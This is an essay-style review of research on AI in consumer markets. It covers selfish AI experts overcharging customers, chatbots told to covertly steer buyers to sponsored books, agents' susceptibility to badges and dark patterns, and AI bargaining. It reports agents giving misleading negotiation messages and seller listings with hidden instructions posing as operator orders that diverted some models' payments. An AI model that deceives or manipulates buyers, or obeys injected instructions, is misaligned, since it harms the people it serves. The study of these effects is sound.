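Repetition helped only some customers. In a 16-round version with no rules, almost all customers took part once prices had fallen, and the self-interested experts planned to undertreat nearly every time. When customers could recognise these experts from earlier rounds, the four customers earned $55 in total, but they would have earned $102 by staying away. When the experts had no stated goal, being able to recognise them raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184.

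Requiring experts to solve the problem worked much better. In the one-round game, every customer took part and undertreatment disappeared. Some experts still overcharged, but that only moved money from customers to experts. A newer model might interpret the price list correctly, but it would still lack the information to tell whether its own problem was big or small.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) had people play customers in a one-round version of the same game. Some faced human experts, and others faced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to care only about the expert's income. The figures are average total earnings for groups of four customers and four experts. If all four customers stayed away, they would earn 6.4 in total.

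| Rule | Customers of human experts | Human experts | Customers of AI experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Customer sees the treatment | 8.6 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Expert must solve the problem | 10.1 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 12.4 |

The comparison is biased against the AI because the people playing experts were free to act decently, while the AI was instructed to be selfish. Only 15% to 20% of the human experts overcharged, even though doing so would have earned them more. When Claude was instructed to maximise everyone's total income, it usually overcharged if it was required to solve the customer's problem, but otherwise treated customers honestly.

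One advantage of software over a mechanic is that a customer can read its instructions. In a further experiment, human experts could let an AI decide for them and could choose its goal. When customers saw the goal, AI experts set to maximise total income took business from selfish ones, and the market became very efficient without any other rule. The improvement vanished when the goal was hidden. Erlei had set up the experiment so that customers could rely on the goal they saw, but a real customer would need some proof that the displayed instructions were the ones in use.

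### When lying pays

Most buyers will never check most claims, even with AI, so checking helps them mainly by discouraging sellers from lying. As for the assistant's owner tempted to steer a buyer, honesty pays when the chance of getting caught, d, times the resulting loss, L, exceeds the gain, G:

d × L > G

If a seller gains 20 by lying and loses 100 when caught, lying is profitable until the chance of being caught reaches 20%. Lying would still be profitable if software tripled that chance from 5% to 15%.

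What a seller loses if caught lying matters as much as the chance of being caught. An established retailer could lose years of business, while a marketplace seller who can easily open a new account may lose only 10, so even certain detection would not deter that seller from a lie worth 20. Cunningham's 2023 essay credits Meta and YouTube with greatly reducing misinformation between 2016 and 2020, mainly by penalising publishers that had spread false claims, which did not require the platforms to judge every new claim as it appeared.

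False alarms weaken the deterrent. If a checker wrongly flags honest sellers 10% of the time, they lose 10 on average, and the checker has to catch 30% of liars before honesty pays.

AI also makes it cheaper to lie convincingly. Suppose forging a car's service history used to take work worth 15 to the seller. The lie then earned a net gain of only 5, and a detection rate of 5% was enough to prevent it. If AI cuts the cost of forgery to almost nothing, the detection rate has to rise to 20%. The same applies to a photograph of a spotless hotel room, a certificate for organic cotton, and reviews, which a dishonest seller once had to write one by one or pay others to write.

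Buyers may be slow to notice that a professional look is no longer evidence of care. Capital Gains' *Cheaper Production Makes Verification Expensive* argues that people go on trusting formats that used to be expensive. When a good video cost a lot to make, checking its facts added relatively little to the total, so a professional look was some evidence that the maker had been careful.

AI detectors have a mixed record. According to the 2023 essay, OpenAI withdrew its detector for AI-written text six months after announcing it, and the New York Times could easily fool every image detector it tried. The detector in the complaints study flagged almost nothing written before ChatGPT, which suggests that false alarms were rare. But the consumers in that study had no particular reason to hide their use of AI, whereas a forger does and can test each version of a fake against the detector. Detecting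 AI is also a poor way to detect lies, because an honest seller may use AI to write an accurate advert.

Checking where evidence came from is more promising, as the research group Forethought considers this hard to fake. An assistant could look up a certificate's number in the certifier's own register instead of trusting the copy the seller sends. A marketplace could accept reviews only from people who have bought the product. A seller could still buy their own goods to review them, but each fake review would cost them the marketplace's commission.

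Buyers can forge evidence too. A buyer could send a shop an AI-generated picture of a cracked vase and get a refund on an intact one. A shop that has lost money this way will demand more proof from honest customers as well.

AI therefore raises the chance of catching some lies much more than others:

| Seller's claim | What would settle it | Effect of AI on detection |
|---|---|---|
| "You can cancel at any time" | The contract | Large |
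| "You owe us this amount" | An itemised bill and the billing rules | Large, once the buyer has the bill |
| "Nobody sells it cheaper" | Other shops' prices | Large, if those shops let the assistant look |
| "It has never been in an accident" | Insurance and repair records | Depends on what the records cover |
| "This photo shows the actual room" | A visit, or proof of where the photo came from | Small, and fakes are cheaper |
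| "The gearbox is sound" | A mechanic's inspection | Small |
| "You needed new brake pads" | The old pads, or records of many similar repairs | Small without such records |

### What checking lacks

For several of these claims, better access to information would help an assistant more than better reasoning. Suppose an assistant spots a false service history 80% of the time when it has the garage's own records, but can get them for only one car in ten. It then catches 8% of false histories. Perfect reasoning would raise that to 10%, still only half the rate needed to keep sellers honest in the example above. Getting records for three cars in ten would raise it from 8% to 24% with no improvement in reasoning.

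Pooled records can reveal cheating that no single customer could detect. Suppose garages replace the brake pads in 30% of services on cars of a certain age, and one garage replaces them in 60%. Each of its customers sees only one plausible repair. But over 50 services, an honest garage would replace about 15 sets of pads, and would almost never replace 30 by chance. The garage might have an innocent explanation, such as customers who drive in hilly country, so software would need records with that kind of detail to judge the garage's honesty without inspecting the brakes.

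A field experiment supports the emphasis on shared experience. In this 2023 study by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, cited by Erlei, customers did better when they could use online ratings, but not when they could diagnose the problem themselves. An expert may have less to fear from one well-informed customer than from a bad rating that future customers will read. AI might give customers a better diagnosis than those in the study had, but they would still need some way to make the expert act on it.

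Other claims need evidence that doesn't exist yet. Somebody has to test a sample to find out whether a $30 tub of protein powder contains lead. If the test costs $200, no single buyer will pay for it, though it would cost 10,000 buyers two cents each. A company with millions of users could arrange that, and its software could suggest which products to test first, but it would still need a laboratory to run the tests.

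Buyers are losing some of the shared data they already have. In August 2026, the CFPB said it would stop publishing consumers' descriptions of their complaints because they give only one side (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Berry's June 2026 article, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before. The agency blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for abusing the system. AI may add to this pressure. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that British public bodies are struggling with large numbers of AI-assisted complaints.

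The CFPB has some reason to stop posting complaint narratives, since each is one person's unproven account and AI makes it easy to write many of them. But consumer advocates warn that the decision will make patterns of misconduct harder for the public to see, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. An AI assistant checking a bank for its user could have searched the narratives for other customers who had paid the same unexpected fee. Shin and colleagues also needed the narratives to study whether AI helps people get their money back, and nobody will be able to repeat that study with public data on new complaints.

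## Whether buyers and their software can resist AI-driven selling

Access to records protects buyers mainly against false claims. Sellers can also influence a choice without saying anything false, through praise, mentions of a product's popularity or the order of a list. Shoppers may face these tactics when they talk to a chatbot, or they may send an AI agent to shop for them. Researchers have tested both people and agents but have seldom compared them directly.

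### People talking to a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes two linked experiments from early 2026. In them, 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks each chose one to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. One in five of the books they saw, picked at random, counted as sponsored.

Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235b. In the mildest version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another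 added an instruction for the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score below is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero. Participants could also swap their book for $1, and could reconsider after the researchers told them which books were sponsored.

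| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| The same, with intent hidden | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

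Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the persuasive chatbot redirected about half of those who would otherwise have chosen something else. The five models did not differ significantly.

The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, and the true effect could be anything from zero to a fall of about 12 points. The warning and labels may help somewhat, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

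Few people noticed the persuasion. When the chatbot persuaded openly, 22.3% reported any bias, and most of the books they named were sponsored. When it hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias. The detection scores imply that about one person in ten suspected bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally, so hidden persuasion aroused little more suspicion than neutral descriptions did. An assistant's owner who wanted commissions but feared losing customers might well accept the lower sales that came with hiding the persuasion.

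In each group, between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants kept their book instead of taking the dollar, and the differences between groups were not significant. After the explanation, the share fell by about five points in the groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their mind. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people.

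The result may instead show that most participants didn't much care which book they got. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred two dollars. People who are nearly indifferent are much easier to redirect than people choosing a mattress or a pension.

The sponsored books were also no worse than the others on average, because the researchers had chosen them at random. People who followed the chatbot's advice lost little, so we would expect them to keep their books about as often as anyone else. The experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot could talk people into a worse or more expensive product. It covered one kind of product in a single session, and participants had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere. Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser might do better than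 this chatbot by promoting each book to the readers most likely to want it.

The chatbots promoted sponsored books mainly by praising them and linking them to the reader's tastes, while giving the other books caveats or a flat sentence or two. Sponsored books sold best in conversations where the chatbot had played down the alternatives. Outright inventions were only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in the rest. A tool that checked each statement would have found little wrong, as with the truthful car advert that leaves out the gearbox.

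### How shopping agents choose

A buyer who delegates a purchase to an AI agent avoids this conversation, but the agent still has to choose on some basis. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested what influences that choice in a mock online shop. An agent had to choose one of eight products, such as toothpastes or desk lamps. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added badges at random. Because of this random assignment, any extra sales of badged products came from the badges and not from the products' quality.

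They then worked out how far a seller could raise its price after each improvement without losing sales. In their estimates for Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.060 to a product's appeal, and a higher price subtracts 1.623 × ln(new price ÷ old price). The two cancel out when the price rises by 92%.

| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from the second row to the first | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
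| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | about 33% | 67% | about 25% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would. A "Sponsored" tag made them less likely to choose a product, lowering a 10% chance of selection to between 7.9% and 8.9%. But few buyers would want to pay twice as much for a product because it was one row higher on the page.

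Telling the agents to ignore position did not substantially reduce its effect, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page. Also telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge. A user can correct some of an agent's biases by stating a preference, but may need the agent's maker to correct others. The maker could, for example, have the agent read the list several times in different orders.

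In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of products. They added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" to some of the listings. These lines raised the chance that a product was chosen by 9.9 percentage points for people, 13.4 for GPT-5 and 37.2 for Claude Sonnet 4. A higher rating raised it by 5 points for people and 61.8 for GPT-5. We can't tell from these results whether an agent chooses better than its owner would.

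Cherep and colleagues' description of the agents as strongly biased is only partly fair. If two similar products cost about the same and one has better reviews, a careful shopper picks that one nearly every time. The most effective line was a claim that the product was the top choice of Wirecutter, a review site, and a buyer who believed it would have good reason to follow it. The effects of order are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was 89 percentage points more likely to choose whichever product it saw first.

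When the researchers told the agents that the user did not trust experts, the effect of expert endorsements almost disappeared. When they said that the user valued experts highly, the agents chose the endorsed product nearly every time, whatever its price or rating. Taking instructions this literally could also hurt buyers. If a buyer mentions being "on a tight budget", an agent might choose the cheapest product regardless of quality, which is probably not what the buyer wants.

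### Taking the first offer

Buyers' agents may also have to deal with sellers' agents, which adds the problem of knowing when to stop looking. Microsoft researchers studied this in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market where customers' AI agents deal with AI agents for restaurants or building contractors. Each customer had one to three items to buy and one or two other requirements, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one.

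An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of its items, and any other order was worth nothing. Suppose a customer wants a table outside and a dish that costs $11 on average, so an order that meets both requirements is worth $22 to her. She gains $12 if she pays $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating, but loses $9 if she pays $9 at one without it. An agent that asks about the seating prevents that loss.

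The better models did ask, and when the software gave them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. When they had to search for themselves, the leading companies' models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. This supports the hope that agents can give buyers information they would not have bothered to collect themselves.

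Longer lists made the results worse, however. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. When offers are easier to check, a wider search should be more valuable, as in the earlier example of the buyer with ten offers, but only if the agent compares what it finds. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

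The buying agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. With three offers on the way, every model chose the first at least 60% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some tests. The agents had instructions to find the lowest price, so they had reason to compare offers. Taking the first acceptable offer is reasonable when a delay would hurt the buyer or all the offers are alike. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business 10 to 30 times the chance of a sale, so if real agents behaved like this, a restaurant would gain more from faster software than from better food.

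### Web pages designed to trick people

Many shopping sites use design tricks called dark patterns, such as preselected extras, countdown timers and cancellation pages that are hard to find. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that these tricks work more often on software agents than on people, even though software doesn't get tired or embarrassed. On 600 pages built for the test, the tricks worked on people 31% of the time and on agents between 60% and 79% of the time. On 100 saved copies of real pages, the rates were 33% for people and 55% to 71% for agents.

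Tricks that put obstacles in the user's way worked on 44% of people, and on every agent at least 86% of the time. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that software will persist with an awkward cancellation page. Timers and other false urgency worked on 23% of people and on agents at least half the time, although the scarcity badge in Allouah and colleagues' shop never increased sales. Cuvin and colleagues also found that larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more vulnerable.

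A second test contradicts much of this. *SusBench* (2025) compared 29 people with five agents. People avoided the tricks 67.5% of the time, the best agent 68.3%, and the other four between 62.4% and 66.0%. People fell for about a third of the tricks in both studies, but agents fell for them about twice as often in the first study as in *SusBench*. The difference can't be due to the model alone, because the best agent in *SusBench* used GPT-5, which fell for 71% of the constructed tricks in the first study. The choice of tricks and the software that lets a model read and click on a page probably both matter.

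### Whether newer models do better

Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. The agents visited a mock grocery site and chose between two products in each of six categories. In some runs the site preselected one product, and in others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. Without either nudge, agents would choose each product half the time on average.

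The agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time when they answered straight away and 86% when they reasoned at length first. They followed the satisfaction label 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. Reasoning helped most with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which went from keeping the preselected product 84% of the time to 48%, about the rate expected by chance. Halimeh and colleagues report that both influences affected the agents more than they affected people in the original experiment.

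The agent followed the label 98% of the time, but the user had asked only for groceries for a meal with friends and had stated no preferences. When two products are similar and the agent has nothing else to go on, other customers' satisfaction is a reasonable tie-breaker. Buyers need to know whether the agent would still follow the label if that product cost much more.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure how much more a model will pay for a product because of a sentence added to its listing. They show the model two equally good products at the same price, add a sentence to one listing, and raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. Six of the additions each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 pair of headphones, the weakest of the six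 would cost the buyer at most $1.60 and the strongest up to $21.40.

The models would pay considerably more for a product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". This was one of the most valuable additions to a listing, even though the two statements mean the same thing and don't justify different prices. The seven models in the main part of this test are mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, so the method is more useful than the exact prices.

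Newer models seem better in some ways. Allouah and colleagues found that agents had improved at tasks with one clearly best product. Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that agents looked at more listings than human shoppers did and paid less attention to rank when deciding what to inspect. The agents tended to neglect the middle of a list, but less so when they reasoned for longer. A later poster on the Allouah project, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, reports that position and platform badges still affected the choices of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. So longer reasoning appears to weaken the effect of a product's place on the page, but there is little sign that it weakens the effect of popularity or endorsements.

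### Listings written for AI readers

Sellers have already begun to adapt, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation. Allouah and colleagues tested a simple version. They gave a second AI a product's description and its competitors' market shares, and asked it to make the description more appealing to the shopping agent without inventing features. They then repeated the shopping trials with only that description changed.

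The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three quarters of cases, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. But one phone cover gained 23.6 points and one mousepad 21.8, although neither product had improved.

Rewriting product descriptions to suit shopping software could sometimes help buyers. A description that states which phone a cover fits is more useful than one full of adjectives, whether the reader is a person or a program. But sellers may keep any wording that sells, useful or not. They can also test wording far more easily on software than on people, because they can run the shopping model itself hundreds of times before showing the page to anybody.

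Other sellers will cheat. Some of the restaurants and contractors in Magentic Marketplace claimed awards they had not won, invented satisfied customers or spread rumours about their rivals' hygiene. Others hid instructions in their descriptions, written to look like orders from the agent's operator. This can work because a language model receives both its instructions and the web pages it reads as text, and has to distinguish between them.

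Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most, though the more aggressive hidden instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models did much worse, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the cheating seller. A buyer's protection depended heavily on the model, and someone using a shop's free assistant may not know which model it uses.

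Honest sellers may feel forced to manipulate AI search assistants if their competitors do. Buecheler and colleagues cite a study in which manipulated web pages got working assistants to promote one seller's products and discredit competing ones. Each seller gained by doing this, but as more did it, the assistants recommended every product less often. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

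### One shopper's mistake and a million copies of it

Letting an AI agent do the buying does remove some human weaknesses. An agent isn't tempted by the smell of food, doesn't shop out of boredom, and doesn't feel pressure to please a friendly salesperson. If it buys without showing the buyer any sales talk, a chatbot like the one in the book experiment can't persuade the buyer. This most helps people who know what they want but tend to give in to temptation or sales pressure.

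But delegation replaces other weaknesses with similar ones. A buyer who looks only at the first few results may get an agent that accepts the first offer, and one who follows the crowd may get an agent that follows it more closely. Delegation also adds new weaknesses. Hidden instructions can manipulate an agent, whereas a person who noticed them would only find them odd. *When Agents Shop for You* warns that sellers can infer how much buyers would pay from what buyers tell their agents about themselves.

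Even if agents made no more mistakes than people, it would matter that many of them made the same ones. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each choose between a good kettle and a bad one, and each has a 30% chance of picking the bad one. If their mistakes are unrelated, between 250 and 350 of them will almost always buy the bad kettle, so the good one will outsell it. If they all instead use one model that picks the worse product in three markets out of ten, the average shopper makes as many mistakes as before, but in those three markets every shopper buys the worse product.

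Makers of the better products in those markets may give up or copy the worse ones. Meanwhile, the worse products collect reviews, which make agents even more likely to choose them. Shoppers who see through a seller can also protect those who don't, as in Varian's model, but not if everybody relies on the same software. Real agents vary more than this example allows, though Allouah and colleagues found that agents often concentrated on a few products and never chose others.

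Sellers also have more to gain from finding a flaw that many buyers share. If finding wording that earns an extra $2 per sale from one model costs a seller $5,000 in testing, the search isn't worthwhile for a single shopper. But if that model makes 100,000 purchases from the seller, the wording brings in an extra $200,000. Even a rare flaw can therefore be profitable if sellers can find it.

*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulates two sellers offering subscriptions with complicated fees to an AI buyer, which picks one or neither. The buyer finds the best option 84% of the time with a calculator, but only 69% when given a verified total for each offer instead. Yet consumers do better with the verified totals once each seller sets the prices and wording that suit it best against that buyer, gaining at least 53 units, against 33 with the calculator. The buyer makes fewer mistakes with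 the calculator, but sellers can profit more from them. The result is fragile, because the advantage sometimes reversed when Ning recalculated it with different samples of the test cases.

Differences between models give buyers some protection. When Allouah and colleagues gave agents a plain list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third, so no single position was best with all three. But all three favoured items with the platform's badge, so a shop that awards such a badge could influence agents from several companies at once. The models in Parikh's tests also often recommended the same brands.

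When copies of an AI shopping agent share a flaw, the developer can repair them all at once, which nobody can do for a million shoppers who fall for countdown timers. But the developer has to learn of the flaw first, and a seller who profits from it has a strong incentive not to report it. Repairs can also disrupt honest businesses. Allouah and colleagues found that a model update could drastically change products' market shares, so a company might lose much of its business overnight without having changed its product or price.

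## What happens when AI bargains for both sides

After a buyer chooses a product, the price may still be negotiable. If the buyer and the seller both use AI agents to negotiate, the price depends on how good each agent is and on what each knows about the other side.

Suppose a shopkeeper would sell a bag of rice for as little as $1 and a customer would pay as much as $2. The prices in between form the bargaining range. Any of them leaves both people better off and divides $1 of gain between them. At $1.50 they share it equally, and at $1.90 the shopkeeper gets 90 cents.

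Knowing the other side's limit should be worth a lot. If a customer would pay up to $2 and a shopkeeper would accept as little as $1, a shopkeeper who knew the customer's limit and could name the price would charge $2, as with personalised pricing, while a customer in the same position would pay $1. Haggling is more complicated because either side can refuse and make another offer, but theories of bargaining generally predict that the better-informed side gets most of the gain.

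### Stronger and weaker agents in a real market

The best evidence from trade in real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office told Claude what they wanted to sell or buy and the prices they had in mind. The interviews took less than ten minutes. Each person got $100 to spend. For a week, their Claude agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting them.

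Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

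Many items sold in more than one version of the market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. It estimated that a stronger agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Combining the two estimates shows how the price of an item should change from what two weaker agents would agree on:

| | Weaker agent buys | Stronger agent buys |
|---|---|---|
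| **Weaker agent sells** | no change | $2.45 lower |
| **Stronger agent sells** | $2.68 higher | $0.23 higher |

A better agent on one side moved the price by about a fifth of the median, but when both sides had better agents, the effects almost cancelled out. The difference could be larger in individual cases. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

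These estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The raw averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. When identical items are compared, the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45 of that gap, so most of the rest probably reflects which items were sold. Anthropic sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the expensive one is worth having.

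People who got the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

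The ranking is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because 28 people are too few. If two thirds of all users preferred the Opus result, a test this small would still miss that preference more often than not. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence. A buyer who pays $14 for something a better agent could have got for $12 has no obvious reason to complain, since both prices may be well below what the item is worth to them.

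### Whether instructions matter

Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to drive a hard bargain. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in the interview. After Anthropic adjusted for those asking prices, the difference was about $1. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers. Both of these smaller differences could have been due to chance.

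Anthropic's data are too imprecise to support, for buyers, its conclusion that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. The estimate is compatible with aggressive instructions saving buyers $3 an item, which is more than the estimated benefit of a stronger model. The market was also friendly, with colleagues trading things they wanted to clear out.

*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) compared bargaining by people with bargaining by agents that people had instructed, and found that both people's demographic characteristics and their prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. Anthropic describes this as being in some tension with its own finding from Project Deal. One possible explanation is that in Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone in much the same way and the answers went into each agent's instructions, so people's skill at writing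 prompts mattered less. If that is the reason, an assistant that asks good questions could help inexperienced buyers more than one that gives them an empty text box.

Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), tested the importance of instructions more thoroughly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did.

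Anthropic reports that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. Participants ranked ten books themselves, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but chance alone would give 50%. A stronger negotiator can get a better price and still buy the wrong item. In the earlier market, an agent that also lacked information about its owner bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.

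Agents can also get a bad price for the right product. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate over consumer products and found that weaker agents cost their users money. Some agents also exceeded their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, made a similar mistake in *Who Should Know What?* by Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026). It tried to accept an offer that was worse than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side's limit, but never when it knew both limits. A buyer could prevent the most expensive of these mistakes with a spending cap that the payment system enforces.

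### When knowing less gets a better price

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether agents profit from knowing the other side's limit. Two copies of the same model bargained over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two.

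In some negotiations only one side knew the other's limit, while the uninformed side knew the range it came from. For rice, the seller's limit could be anything from $1.20 to $2.10 and the buyer's anything from $2.10 to $3.00. Theory suggests that the informed side should do better. In all five models, it did worse:

| Model | Buyer's share of the gain when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
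|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The opening offers explain much of this. Suppose the seller would accept $1.65 for the rice and the buyer would pay $2.55. An uninformed buyer's agent may open at $1.25, because for all it knows the seller might accept $1.20. The informed seller's agent asks for only, say, $2.30, even though it knows the buyer would pay $2.55. If both concede at the same rate, they meet at about $1.78, much closer to the seller's limit than to the buyer's. In the tests, uninformed agents opened with an offer that the other side could not profitably accept about two thirds of the time, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew both limits. Informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more.

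A buyer's agent might do well because it doesn't know how little room the seller has. Miceli-Barone and colleagues recall the economist Thomas Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, since a negotiator who can't see why they should give way may hold out longer. But the set-up helped, because the two ranges never overlapped and so even an uninformed agent could be sure that a deal was possible. In a real house sale, the seller may stop replying to a buyer who makes an absurdly low offer.

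GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of the informed agents' messages from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against their own interest). Their average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents scored slightly above the midpoint for trust, yet they still got the better deals, so the misleading messages must have done little to help the informed agents.

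### When one side has the last word

Erdogan and colleagues found a different result when agents took turns making offers. They tested ten models, some released this year, with one copy of each model as the buyer and another as the seller. The agents exchanged two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject, so whoever started also made the last offer. In theory, that agent can demand nearly the whole gain from the deal if it knows the other's limit, because the other must accept or get nothing.

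With two messages, one agent makes the only offer, as in a shop with a fixed price. When both GPT-5.1 agents knew that a deal was possible but not the other's limit, a seller who made the offer got 69% of the gain on average. When each knew the other's exact limit, the seller got 97%. For the rice with a range of $1 to $2, that would raise the price from $1.69 to $1.97. When the buyer made the offer and both knew the limits, the seller got 0.4%, which would make the price just over $1.

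Longer negotiations usually led to a more even split. With six messages and full information, GPT-5.1 sellers got 75% when they started and 33% when they responded. Two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave one side nearly everything in the two-message version, but in longer negotiations they reached splits about as even as 71–29 and 64–36. Grok 4.7 stayed much closer to the theory, and its sellers got 99% when they started, even with six messages.

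The two studies differ in their bargaining rules as well as their models. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues let both sides know both limits, the division was close to even, because both made offers at the same time and neither could make a final offer. Most shops do make the final offer, since they set a price and the buyer decides whether to pay it. A buyer whose limit is known to the seller is therefore at a greater disadvantage in an ordinary online shop than in a long negotiation over a used car. An agent could improve the buyer's position by making counteroffers or turning to another shop.

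Knowing more can also make both sides too greedy to trade. Suppose the shopkeeper would accept as little as $1, the customer would pay as much as $2, and both know this. If each has to submit one price without seeing the other's, the shopkeeper may ask for $1.80 and the customer may offer $1.20. They then make no deal and lose the $1 they could have shared.

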